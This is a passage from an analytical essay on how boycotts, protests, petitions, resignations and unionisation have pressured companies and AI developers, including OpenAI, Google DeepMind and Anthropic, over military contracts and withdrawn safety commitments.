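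Although the boycott dominated social media and the news, Goya's sales rose 22%. They rose 56.4% in heavily Republican counties and did not fall significantly among Latino households, the company's core customers. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), which describes records from 33,486 households, gives several reasons why the Goya boycott had little effect. Only 7% of American households bought Goya products regularly and could therefore stop, whereas any shopper could join the buycott in support of the brand. Loyal customers had no real substitute for some products, such as Goya's adobo seasoning. Other people also don't see which beans a family buys, so boycotting them does little to impress friends. SciTechDaily reports one exception, a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties that lasted up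 to eight weeks.

Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in a comment on the study, warn against generalising from Goya. Unanue announced a large food donation on the same occasion, and Trump and his daughter posed for pictures with Goya products, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. They also question whether sales were the right measure. Unanue had spoken without the company's endorsement, so the boycotters' logical aim was to get the board to discipline him. The board voted to censure him less than six months later, although sales had never suffered.

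Other boycotts have cut sales sharply where customers had a good alternative. When Chinese buyers boycotted French cars around the 2008 Olympics, the French brands lost about a quarter of their market share in the worst month. They lost as much as a third in another boycott after the French president met the Dalai Lama. Neither boycott lasted long. Buyers could choose a German or Japanese car instead, so they gave up little by refusing a French one, as the punisher's condition requires.

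Surveys exaggerate how many people take part in boycotts. *Coke, Pepsi or Mecca Cola?* (2017) uses a survey of 820 Algerian students, taken after the Abu Ghraib prison scandal of 2004, to examine why people who say they boycott a product often go on buying it. That gap could help explain why few boycotts hurt their targets. Spotify, a music service with monthly subscriptions, is a closer parallel to a chatbot than any of these. Tuchman found that its subscriber numbers kept growing despite a boycott.

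### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to abandon ChatGPT, began before the event that made it famous. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*, its organisers, who describe themselves as democracy activists, objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund aligned with Trump, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The historian Rutger Bregman also argued for a boycott, citing Brockman's donation and OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his comparison with the Montgomery bus boycott, which broke segregated transport by concentrating on one company in one city.

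On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after it refused to loosen limits on military use of its models. Hours later Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the department's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the deal was worth up to $200 million. Altman said it contained the same core limits Anthropic had wanted, including human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Critics called him opportunistic because he had supported Anthropic's position before signing the deal Anthropic rejected.

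Users reacted within a day to OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to show that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, against an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. One-star reviews rose by 775%. A Reddit post telling people to cancel their accounts got 30,000 upvotes, and protesters picketed OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and chalked the pavement outside.

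The 295% rise in uninstalls made headlines, but a low count can quadruple without much effect on the number of users. Lee's other figures help put the rise in context.

| Change from the previous day | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
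| Global daily users, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

ChatGPT's daily users probably fell that weekend partly because fewer people were at work or school. On the Sunday, the app had only 2% fewer American users than on the previous Monday. Worldwide, the number rose again on 2 March. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so its 3% rise that day added about 18 times as many people as Claude's 10% rise.

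Uninstalls averaged three times their normal level over the four days from 28 February, so the extra uninstalls amounted to about eight ordinary days' worth. That is a real loss, but a company of OpenAI's size could make it up with a moderately successful new feature.

QuitGPT soon announced that more than 2.5 million people had joined. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported this as the number of users who had already left. But according to Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the total included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. The website TechRounder traced the figure to a banner that described it as an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have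 been fewer than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

### Separating the boycott from everything else

ChatGPT's growth slowed that spring. It had 168% more monthly users in January than a year earlier, but only 78% more in April. These figures alone don't show that the boycott caused the slowdown.

Other factors could also explain ChatGPT's slower growth. Futurism reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, both before the boycott. The April comparison was also with an unusually strong period, because a popular image generator had brought ChatGPT a rush of new users in the spring of 2025. Rivals had improved too. Claude, which was 124th in the American App Store on 28 January, had been rising for weeks, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Its spring downloads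 were up 1,000% on a year earlier, compared with 14% for ChatGPT.

According to Futurism, ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Part of the increase comes from ChatGPT having many more users. If its user growth rate in March was between the January and April rates, each user was roughly two to three times as likely to uninstall the app as in March 2025. In April, each user was about 30% more likely to do so than a year earlier. The March increase looks like a boycott, but the April increase is small enough that better rivals could explain it, though some of it may come from people who heard about the boycott late.

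ChatGPT later regained its lead over Claude, and in May it reached a billion monthly users. So the boycott probably caused a sharp rise in departures for a few weeks, and it may have helped make Claude widely known, but it did not noticeably change the number of people using ChatGPT.

The boycott's cost to OpenAI depends on how many of those who left were paying, because subscriptions were the company's largest source of revenue. Futurism reported that OpenAI expected the number of people on its $20-a-month plan to fall by roughly 80%, to nine million, which implies that about 45 million people, or one in twenty weekly users, were on it beforehand. If all 2.5 million supporters left and one in twenty of them was paying, OpenAI lost 125,000 subscribers and $7.5 million a quarter. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.9, losing that revenue permanently is equivalent to losing $75 million today,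 less than half of the contract's maximum value.

About 333,000 paying subscribers would have had to leave permanently to match $200 million, or about 970,000 if they all came back after a year. A campaign that can draw on hundreds of millions of users could reach those numbers if it concentrates on people who pay. Free users who leave save OpenAI the cost of answering their questions, though they will matter more if the company manages to make money from advertising.

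QuitGPT was easier to join than most boycotts. Users posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing a user's saved information from another chatbot. But people who switched can return to ChatGPT just as easily when OpenAI releases a better model.

### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, two days after the uninstalls peaked, Altman said that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to add clarifications to the agreement. He said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services under the deal, and that supplying them would require a further change to the contract. He later called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

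By the standard of King's research, this counts as a concession, and it came unusually fast. Lost income can hardly have caused it, because subscribers pay by the month and most of the losses had not yet occurred. Bad press and objections from OpenAI's own staff are likelier causes, and Altman may simply have had second thoughts about a contract written in a hurry.

The concession also required OpenAI to give up little. OpenAI kept the contract, so customers who wanted it out of the military got only clearer wording. A follow-on agreement can remove the limit on intelligence agencies, and outsiders may not hear about it because the work is classified. The concession also didn't address the political donations that had started QuitGPT, which had already been made.

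Companies often respond to a boycott by reassuring the public rather than giving in. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted firms publicise their good conduct, which dilutes the bad coverage without conceding the boycotters' point. Altman's first announcement, which praised the department's "deep respect for safety", reads much like this, although it came before the boycott had grown.

King has become less sure that companies need to respond to boycotts. In the Institute for Policy Research's 2017 interview *Do Boycotts Work?*, he suggested that firms might do better to wait, because so many boycotts were competing for attention that the public could not follow any of them for long.

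### What customers punish and what they overlook

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, its best-known safety promise. Four days later Claude was the most downloaded app in the American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, having climbed more than twenty places since 22 February.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* attributes the surge to the fight with the Pentagon. The timing supports this, because Claude's downloads jumped on the Friday and Saturday, when the dispute dominated the news. The downloads show no sign that the withdrawal on the Tuesday put anyone off.

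One explanation is that most of the new users had never heard of the pause commitment. Explaining why it mattered takes several paragraphs about thresholds and safeguards, and nobody could identify a person harmed by its removal. The Pentagon story could be told in one sentence, and readers on either side could find someone to blame in it. They also had an obvious way to respond, by deleting one app and installing another.

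It also fitted an existing political quarrel. Graphika, which studies online networks, analysed 30 boycott campaigns in *From Consumers to Culture Wars*. It found that politics or ideology drove 80% of them, that complaints about products played a much smaller part, and that the largest share of the campaigns came from the political right. OpenAI's donations and military contract gave the left a reason to punish the company. No political side has taken up safety frameworks in the same way.

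A better-informed customer might have made the same choice. Anthropic had just given up a government contract and accepted an official blacklisting to keep two limits on the use of its models. That sacrifice is evidence that it means some of what it promises, and a customer could reasonably give it more weight than the loss of a commitment the company had already weakened in 2024. A customer who did want to punish the withdrawal would have struggled to find a developer to switch to, because by the summer OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause.

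The episode does suggest that customers can reward a developer for making a visible sacrifice to keep a promise. This helps campaigners, because a developer that expects to gain customers by holding firm has more to lose by giving way. But such rewards only work for promises that the public can see a developer keeping. If a company delays a training run for safety, the public sees only that its product comes out later.

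### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

If customers overlook withdrawn commitments because these are hard to understand, they should be more likely to notice a missed deadline. Google provided a test of this in 2025. By signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, it had promised to assess the risks of its models before deploying them and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the testing.

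On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone without publishing any information about safety testing. The head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release had no safety report yet because it was experimental. Fortune asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. Google published a report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, without mentioning outside testers. On 28 April it added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

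PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, sets out this timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. It accused Google of breaking the spirit of its promise on assessing risk, and of openly violating its promise to explain who did the testing. PauseAI was sensible to claim only a breach of spirit on the first promise, because the text asked companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google could also argue that mentioning an outside tester without naming it is still an explanation of sorts, though a weak one, since the company had declined to answer that question when reporters asked.

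PauseAI called a protest in London for 30 June 2025 and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's largest. It also wrote an open letter that British parliamentarians signed. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background note to the letter, argued that letting Google's breach pass would set a dangerous precedent and weaken the case for future regulation.

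None of this achieved much. The only change Google had made by June was the vague line about outside testers. It added that line two months before the protest, more likely because of reporters' questions than because of campaigners. The campaign does not seem to have changed Google's habits either, since in February 2026, when asked about the upgraded Deep Think mode, the company said its existing evaluations applied.

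The campaign had better evidence than QuitGPT, because anyone could check the dates against a signed commitment. But it did not hurt Google. The model was free, so users had no subscription to cancel, and a hundred demonstrators do not worry a company that is in the news every day. The letter's readers were politicians rather than customers, and its most useful effect would probably be to make later legislation easier to pass, which is a different and slower sanction.

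### Calls to boycott every developer

In September 2026 some critics began to argue for giving up generative AI altogether. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, published the post *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* after employees at leading developers had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Marcus (2026) wrote that these developers were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for the risks.

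Marcus fears catastrophes such as AI-designed diseases or attacks on infrastructure, though he does not expect extinction. He blames systems that are too unreliable to trust with so much power. He wants developers to stop building such systems, or at least stop deploying them and connecting them to the internet, until the systems can follow instructions consistently. The boycott would end once developers had fixed these problems. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is time to make a deal with China. He calls the boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort", and would prefer government action if he thought it likely.

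Supporters of a general boycott have to give up much more than supporters of QuitGPT did. Someone who left ChatGPT could switch to Claude the same evening, whereas someone who gives up all generative AI loses its help altogether and may have to explain this to an employer. Almost everyone who depends on the tools at work will decide that this is too much to give up. The people who can most easily take part hardly used the tools anyway, so developers lose little when they leave.

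A general boycott also cannot make any single developer keep its word, because it punishes developers that keep their promises as much as those that break them. Anthropic would lose the same customers whether or not it published its risk reports on time, so the boycott would give it no reason to publish them on time.

A boycott of all AI developers better suits a demand on the whole industry than a demand on one company. Developers have said they would pause only if their competitors did, and boycotting all of them would not put any one at a disadvantage. Marcus would end the boycott once companies get their house in order, but that condition is too vague for this purpose. No company can tell when it has met it, and supporters would disagree about whether to go back. A demand for a specific treaty or law would give everyone the same condition for ending the boycott.

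Do Not Accept, another campaign that autumn, takes a similar view of the whole industry. Its film and website present the developers' conduct as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to, with the repeated message that people do not have to accept them. One of the terms is broken safety commitments, and the example given is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, crossed out. This makes the withdrawal of that promise far easier to understand than any scorecard has. But the example appears beside warnings about escaping AI systems and human extinction, so a viewer who is persuaded will probably be angry at AI companies in general rather than at the ones that broke a particular promise.

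### Subscribers and institutions

Consumers matter much more to some developers than to others. OpenAI depends on subscriptions and was under pressure when the boycott began. Futurism reported that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, and it was rumoured to be going public later in the year. Such a company has to persuade investors that its users will stay, so even a short burst of cancellations can hurt it by more than the lost fees. Anthropic is strongest among businesses. A consumer boycott of Claude would embarrass the company, but most of its business customers would keep using it.

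Businesses and public bodies are harder to persuade than individuals, but each is worth as much to a developer as thousands of individual subscribers. In an interview titled *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers said one supporter had collected 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. OpenAI would lose the same income if about 4,200 subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled. The organisers also had supporters at Harvard, Stanford and Columbia.

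Students and staff can press their university in ways that ordinary customers cannot press OpenAI, because they know who makes the decision and will still be there next term. Supporters of tomato pickers used this kind of pressure when they helped to remove Taco Bell from campuses. Students and staff can also ask for something modest, such as a clause that lets the university end its contract early if the developer withdraws a safety commitment. But administrators would have to find another supplier before they could use the clause, and a petition with 500 signatures would not oblige them to look for one.

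## Refusing to work for a developer

The people who build a developer's models can act on it directly by refusing to work for it, whereas students who want their university to drop the developer must first persuade an administrator. Employees outside management count as civil society, and they can slow the company down, which customers and protesters rarely can.

### What a developer loses when researchers leave

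Few people know how to train the most advanced models, and learning takes years. Much of what they know, such as which promising methods failed, is mostly unwritten. Researchers who resign take that knowledge with them, often to a rival, which slows their old employer and speeds up the rival's work. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that the human resources team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, worries so much about departures that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years.

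The hypothetical developer in the comparison with the egg campaigns would lose $1.5 billion by keeping its promise to delay a model for a quarter. If it broke the promise and enough researchers resigned to delay the model by a quarter anyway, it would lose the same amount and gain nothing by cheating. To cost it as much in lost sales, 25 million customers would have to give up a $20-a-month subscription for three months.

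How much researchers lose by refusing to work for a developer depends on where they go next. Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 a year and holds $2 million in unvested shares, which are lost if the researcher leaves. If a rival matches the salary and replaces the shares, the researcher loses little by resigning on principle, apart from the trouble of moving. Taking a university post at $150,000 would cost the researcher $2.45 million in the first year, including the shares.

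A rival developer that offers high pay may have withdrawn the same promise. Four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, so a researcher who objects to that in particular has few well-paid places to go. Refusals that cost researchers little pay therefore mostly move them between developers. Few researchers will leave the industry, because they would have to give up much more pay.

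### Four kinds of refusal

Declining a job offer requires the least sacrifice, but the developer may never learn why the candidate said no. Candidates often turn down offers over pay or location, so one who refuses because of a broken promise has to tell the recruiter, or preferably the public, for the refusal to serve as a sanction.

A resignation is easier to notice, and a senior person's resignation may make the news. But the threat of resigning gives a developer a reason to keep its promise only until the person leaves. After that, restoring the promise can't recover the loss unless the person is willing to come back. Employers can also reduce the disruption by arranging a handover. When René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, resigned over its military work in June 2026, he agreed to stay until the end of August to hand over his projects, according to Business Today's *Management has lost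 its moral compass* (2026).

Employees can also refuse together while keeping their jobs, by signing a petition that hints at resignations, declining certain projects or going on strike. Each of them gives up less than by resigning, and they can do it again. Its weakness is that the employer knows who they are and controls their pay and promotion.

Academics can refuse to collaborate with an institution, visit it or host its researchers. The academics don't depend on the institution for a salary, but many developers could do without their help.

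Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether developers found it harder to hire or keep people after withdrawing a promise. There is no public count, for example, of how many people turned down or left Anthropic because it withdrew its pause commitment. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because people leave for several reasons at once. Google DeepMind lost many well-known researchers in 2026. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions employees who said publicly that they had resigned over a Pentagon contract, but also top researchers, including a co-lead of the Gemini models, who had joined competitors. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) gives three further reasons in its headline.

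### KAIST and Project Maven

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from other countries, led by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it on research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance within days, and they called off the boycott.

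He also said that the university had never planned such weapons. If so, the boycott corrected a misunderstanding, or at most won a public promise that didn't require KAIST to change its plans. The threat was still well designed. The boycotters gave up little, since few of them were probably doing much work with KAIST, while KAIST wanted an international reputation and had a lot to lose. The boycotters also said exactly what would end the boycott, and the president could meet that demand with one statement.

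In spring 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review and had no offensive use. Over 3,000 employees had signed a petition against the project by April, and about 4,000 eventually did. Fortune (2018) reported in May that about a dozen were resigning. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

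The dozen resignations can hardly have hurt a company with about 85,000 employees. The petition probably worried Google more, because roughly one employee in twenty had signed, and engineers at the time could easily find well-paid work elsewhere. Google also had little to gain by refusing the employees' demands, since Maven was a small contract for a company that made its money from advertising.

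The Maven protest affected Google for years. Later in 2018 the company dropped its bid for a military contract worth $10 billion. Even in March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner (2026) reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Customers value a supplier less if they fear its staff may force it to back out, so a successful protest continues to lose the company business long after the petition closes. However, the protest didn't stop the Pentagon from analysing drone footage with AI, because other contractors carried on with the work.

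### OpenAI's staff bring back their chief executive

OpenAI's employees made a much bigger threat in November 2023, for a different purpose. On 17 November the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed a non-profit, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back by 22 November, and most of the directors had gone.

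The board believed the threat, with good reason, and nobody had to carry it out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had hired Altman and offered a job to anyone who followed him, so employees could expect similar work and pay under the same leader. If they had left, the board would have been running an almost empty company. Many also stood to gain if Altman returned, because the company was arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which investors might have called off without him.

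In this case employees used their power against the one body that was supposed to put the mission above profit. Some may have believed Altman would serve the mission better, and the board had given them little reason to think otherwise, since it never explained his dismissal in detail. But the same method could defeat a board that tried to enforce a safety promise. If directors halted a valuable model because its safeguards weren't ready, staff with shares would have a financial reason to oppose them, and a rival might offer them all jobs.

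Microsoft's offer also suggests that people are more likely to resign over a broken promise if they already have paid work arranged. A safety campaign could do something similar by setting up a fund that guaranteed two years' salary to researchers who left on principle. The fund would make their threats to resign more believable, and it would have to pay out only if they left.

### Google's Pentagon contract

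By 2026 Google had withdrawn the pledge that Maven had produced. Turner traces the earlier promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. According to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Google's AI principles of the same year ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed those limits from the principles, though he later said that nothing had changed.

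In late April 2026, news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Google went ahead. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, and staff received a memo saying that the company "proudly" worked with the military.

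*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers who had looked at the terms of Google's contract with the Pentagon thought them weaker than those OpenAI had accepted. The contract states that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but this doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

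| Case | People who refused or threatened to | What else they could do | What the employer or target stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | Over 50 academics abroad | Work with any other university | Research partners and reputation | Assurance within days, but KAIST denied ever planning the weapons |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers, about a dozen resignations | Take similar jobs at many technology companies | Staff and morale, against a small contract | Google did not renew the contract |
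| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Move to Microsoft with Altman | Nearly the whole company | Altman returned |
| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | 600 to 1,000 signers, several resignations | Join rivals, most of which had similar contracts | Some researchers, against its standing with the US government | Google signed and kept the contract |

### Why staff had less power in 2026

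The strongest explanation is that the government had begun to punish refusal. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted such terms. Google could therefore tell its staff that refusing would endanger the company and that its competitors would do the work anyway. In 2018 nobody had threatened to punish Google for leaving Maven. The soy traders faced a similar change when Brazilian states began to penalise them for keeping their promise.

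The threat to resign was also weaker because rivals had signed. An engineer who left Google in protest could join OpenAI or Microsoft, but both had contracts on similar terms. Among the leading American developers, only Anthropic had refused, and it could not hire everyone who might resign.

Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had learned from that dispute and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never announced the 2026 contract to its staff, and some did not know there was a letter to sign. Turner learned from a group chat outside the company that Google had signed. Earlier, he had found potential signers for a petition by posting about the issue on an internal channel and privately messaging people who reacted with a heart.

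A thousand signatures now amount to about half a percent of employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, compared with almost 5% for Maven in 2018, when Alphabet had less than half as many employees. Inside DeepMind, opposition may have been as strong as it was across Google in 2018. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that nearly 200 people, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024. Turner's petition gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. But the people who sell cloud services to governments work elsewhere in the company, and most employees outside the laboratory had no particular reason to feel responsible for Gemini.

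Current and former staff also attribute workers' caution to layoffs across the industry and the expectation that AI will replace engineers. This probably applies more to ordinary software engineers than to DeepMind researchers, whose employer has been trying to retain its staff. Automation could also weaken the threat of leaving, because a departure delays a developer less if AI systems can write most of the departing team's code. The few people who decide which experiments are worth running may keep their leverage for longer.

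Unvested shares matter more at developers that are not yet publicly traded. Employees may expect a stock market listing to make their shares easier to sell and more valuable, which gives them a strong reason not to resign in the year before it. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position in 2026, given the rumours of a listing, whereas Google's staff were not because Alphabet has been publicly traded for decades.

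### The resignation of one star

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thought petitions and mass resignations would fail. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he reasons that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive most of the progress. He hoped to find ten such people, then decided that one might be enough.

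Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had joined when the company had about 30 employees. As an executive, Dean is a borderline member of civil society. But he had personally signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, had publicly criticised government violence, and could have found work anywhere. Turner thought that Dean's departure might ruin the Gemini project, and that Google might fear this more than it feared the administration.

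Turner's petition, with 250 signatures, asked Dean to act on behalf of the staff, so that Dean would not feel alone. Several senior employees indicated privately that they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner also used his holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms, including a review body that Google could not quietly dissolve, so that Dean would have specific demands if Pichai asked what it would take to keep him. On 9 March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and on 17 March he and Turner had lunch.

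Turner will not describe the lunch, but Google signed the contract and Dean stayed. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean probably never threatened to leave. But Dean may have made the threat and been refused, since Google had seen what the government did to Anthropic. He may also have thought he could do more good by staying. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

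Dean did leave in August, to start a company with three colleagues, on the same day that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge, but notes that no public information links the departure to the contract. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news (Fortune, 2026), ten times the average fall King found after a boycott announcement. Investors were also reacting to the change of leadership and to models that were months late, so the figure overstates the effect of losing one scientist. Even so, Turner seems to have been right that a handful of people could cost Google more than a long petition, and the contract suggests that this matters only if they are willing to say beforehand that they would leave.

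The academics Turner approached had less to lose and still held back. In February he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, chairs its steering committee. According to Turner, Russell agreed on stage to seek a statement supporting AI companies against government pressure, and the organisers promised to poll the members. A show of hands in the hall was almost unanimous, but neither the poll nor the statement followed. The organisers told Turner first that there had not been time before the Pentagon's deadline, and then that Anthropic's refusal had made a statement unnecessary. But Google did not sign for another two months.

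This is one participant's account of people who disappointed him. If it is broadly right, academics who had been willing to boycott a Korean university in 2018 would not issue a statement when the target was the American government. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. Another may be that many American academics depend on federal grants, whereas KAIST could not retaliate against the people boycotting it.

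### Whether to stay or leave

Turner left on 9 June without another job. Some of his colleagues thought that people who cared about ethics should stay and influence decisions. Hassabis had reached a similar view. After trying and failing to give DeepMind a partly independent legal structure, he decided that mutual trust and a place in the discussions would do more for safety than formal guarantees.

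Turner replies that having a place in the discussions did not produce a single binding limit in the clearest test the laboratory is likely to face. He also argues that people who sign a pledge and then stay when their employer breaks it give everyone less reason to believe their next pledge. The chain store had the same reason not to give in to a competitor, because doing so would have made its later threats less credible.

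The case for staying is harder to check, because nobody can see the contracts that an employee talked Google out of. There is some evidence for it, since Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Turner accepts that this review has some force, but points out that a contract for any lawful use leaves reviewers no point at which to object, because the government need not tell Google how it uses Gemini. His argument is strong for such contracts but weaker for promises about testing and release dates, because the people who run the tests can see whether the company is keeping its word and would be hard to replace as witnesses.

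He concludes that society should rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws rather than on principled individuals. He may be right about individuals acting alone, and some of his former colleagues have since tried to give employees a way to act together.

### The union at DeepMind

In May 2026 staff at DeepMind's London offices began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI developer. They demanded that Google restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to Google's withdrawal of its commitments in 2025. The union reported that 98% of its members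 at DeepMind had voted in favour, but the whole staff had not been balloted, so the figure is weak evidence of how many staff agreed.

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This started a period of 20 working days, after which the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). They applied in November. By 1 December, organisers were preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 people, in which they needed more votes for than against. They hoped more than half the office would take part.

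A union would fix several weaknesses of the petitions. It has paid officials who will still be there when attention moves on, and it can act repeatedly. Members who strike lose pay only for the days they are out, and they can return as soon as the company restores a promise, which gives the company a reason to restore it. The campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A ten-day strike would cost someone earning £200,000 a year about £7,700, whereas someone who resigns loses their career at DeepMind.

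Management argues that employees may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts. This is a fair point, because union recognition imposed by British law covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include more. The union might do better to demand an individual right to refuse work, which resembles an ordinary term of employment, than an end to Google's Pentagon contract. That right would be a real gain, but Google could assign the project to staff in California who don't have it.

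Organising is becoming easier for other reasons. A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices, including those in King's Cross, London. Staff told Steinhorn that they wanted a union in place before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

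### What the October resignations changed

Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. One of them, Sofia Liguori, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and left six months later. Other AI researchers had recently quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity, but Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing.

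She also published her employment contract, which barred staff from speaking negatively about DeepMind for the rest of their lives. Liguori told Steinhorn that no other leading developer had a clause so strict. Such a clause weakens resignation as a sanction, because the developer loses an employee but avoids the public explanation that might persuade others to follow.

Colleagues checked their own contracts and protested. By early November Google had said that new employees would face no such restriction, though it left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December it was looking at changing those as well. One researcher with a document had achieved more in weeks than a thousand signatures had in months, but this demand was much easier for Google to meet, since it could drop the clause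 without losing any customer and defending it in public was embarrassing. The concession may still matter a good deal, because former staff who can speak freely are among the few people who can tell outsiders about a breach inside a company.

### Promises across companies

When employees of a single developer refuse to do some work, they face the objection that its rivals will do it instead, and only an agreement across companies answers that objection. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number is impressive because the signers work for competitors and publicly endorsed a slowdown in the work they are paid to do.

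But the signatories did not threaten any action if the government ignored them. They also asked the government, not their employers, to act, and several of those employers had already said they would accept a slowdown if others did the same. Signing was therefore fairly safe. The letter is more useful as a list of people who might agree to something stronger, and it lets each of them know that the others exist.

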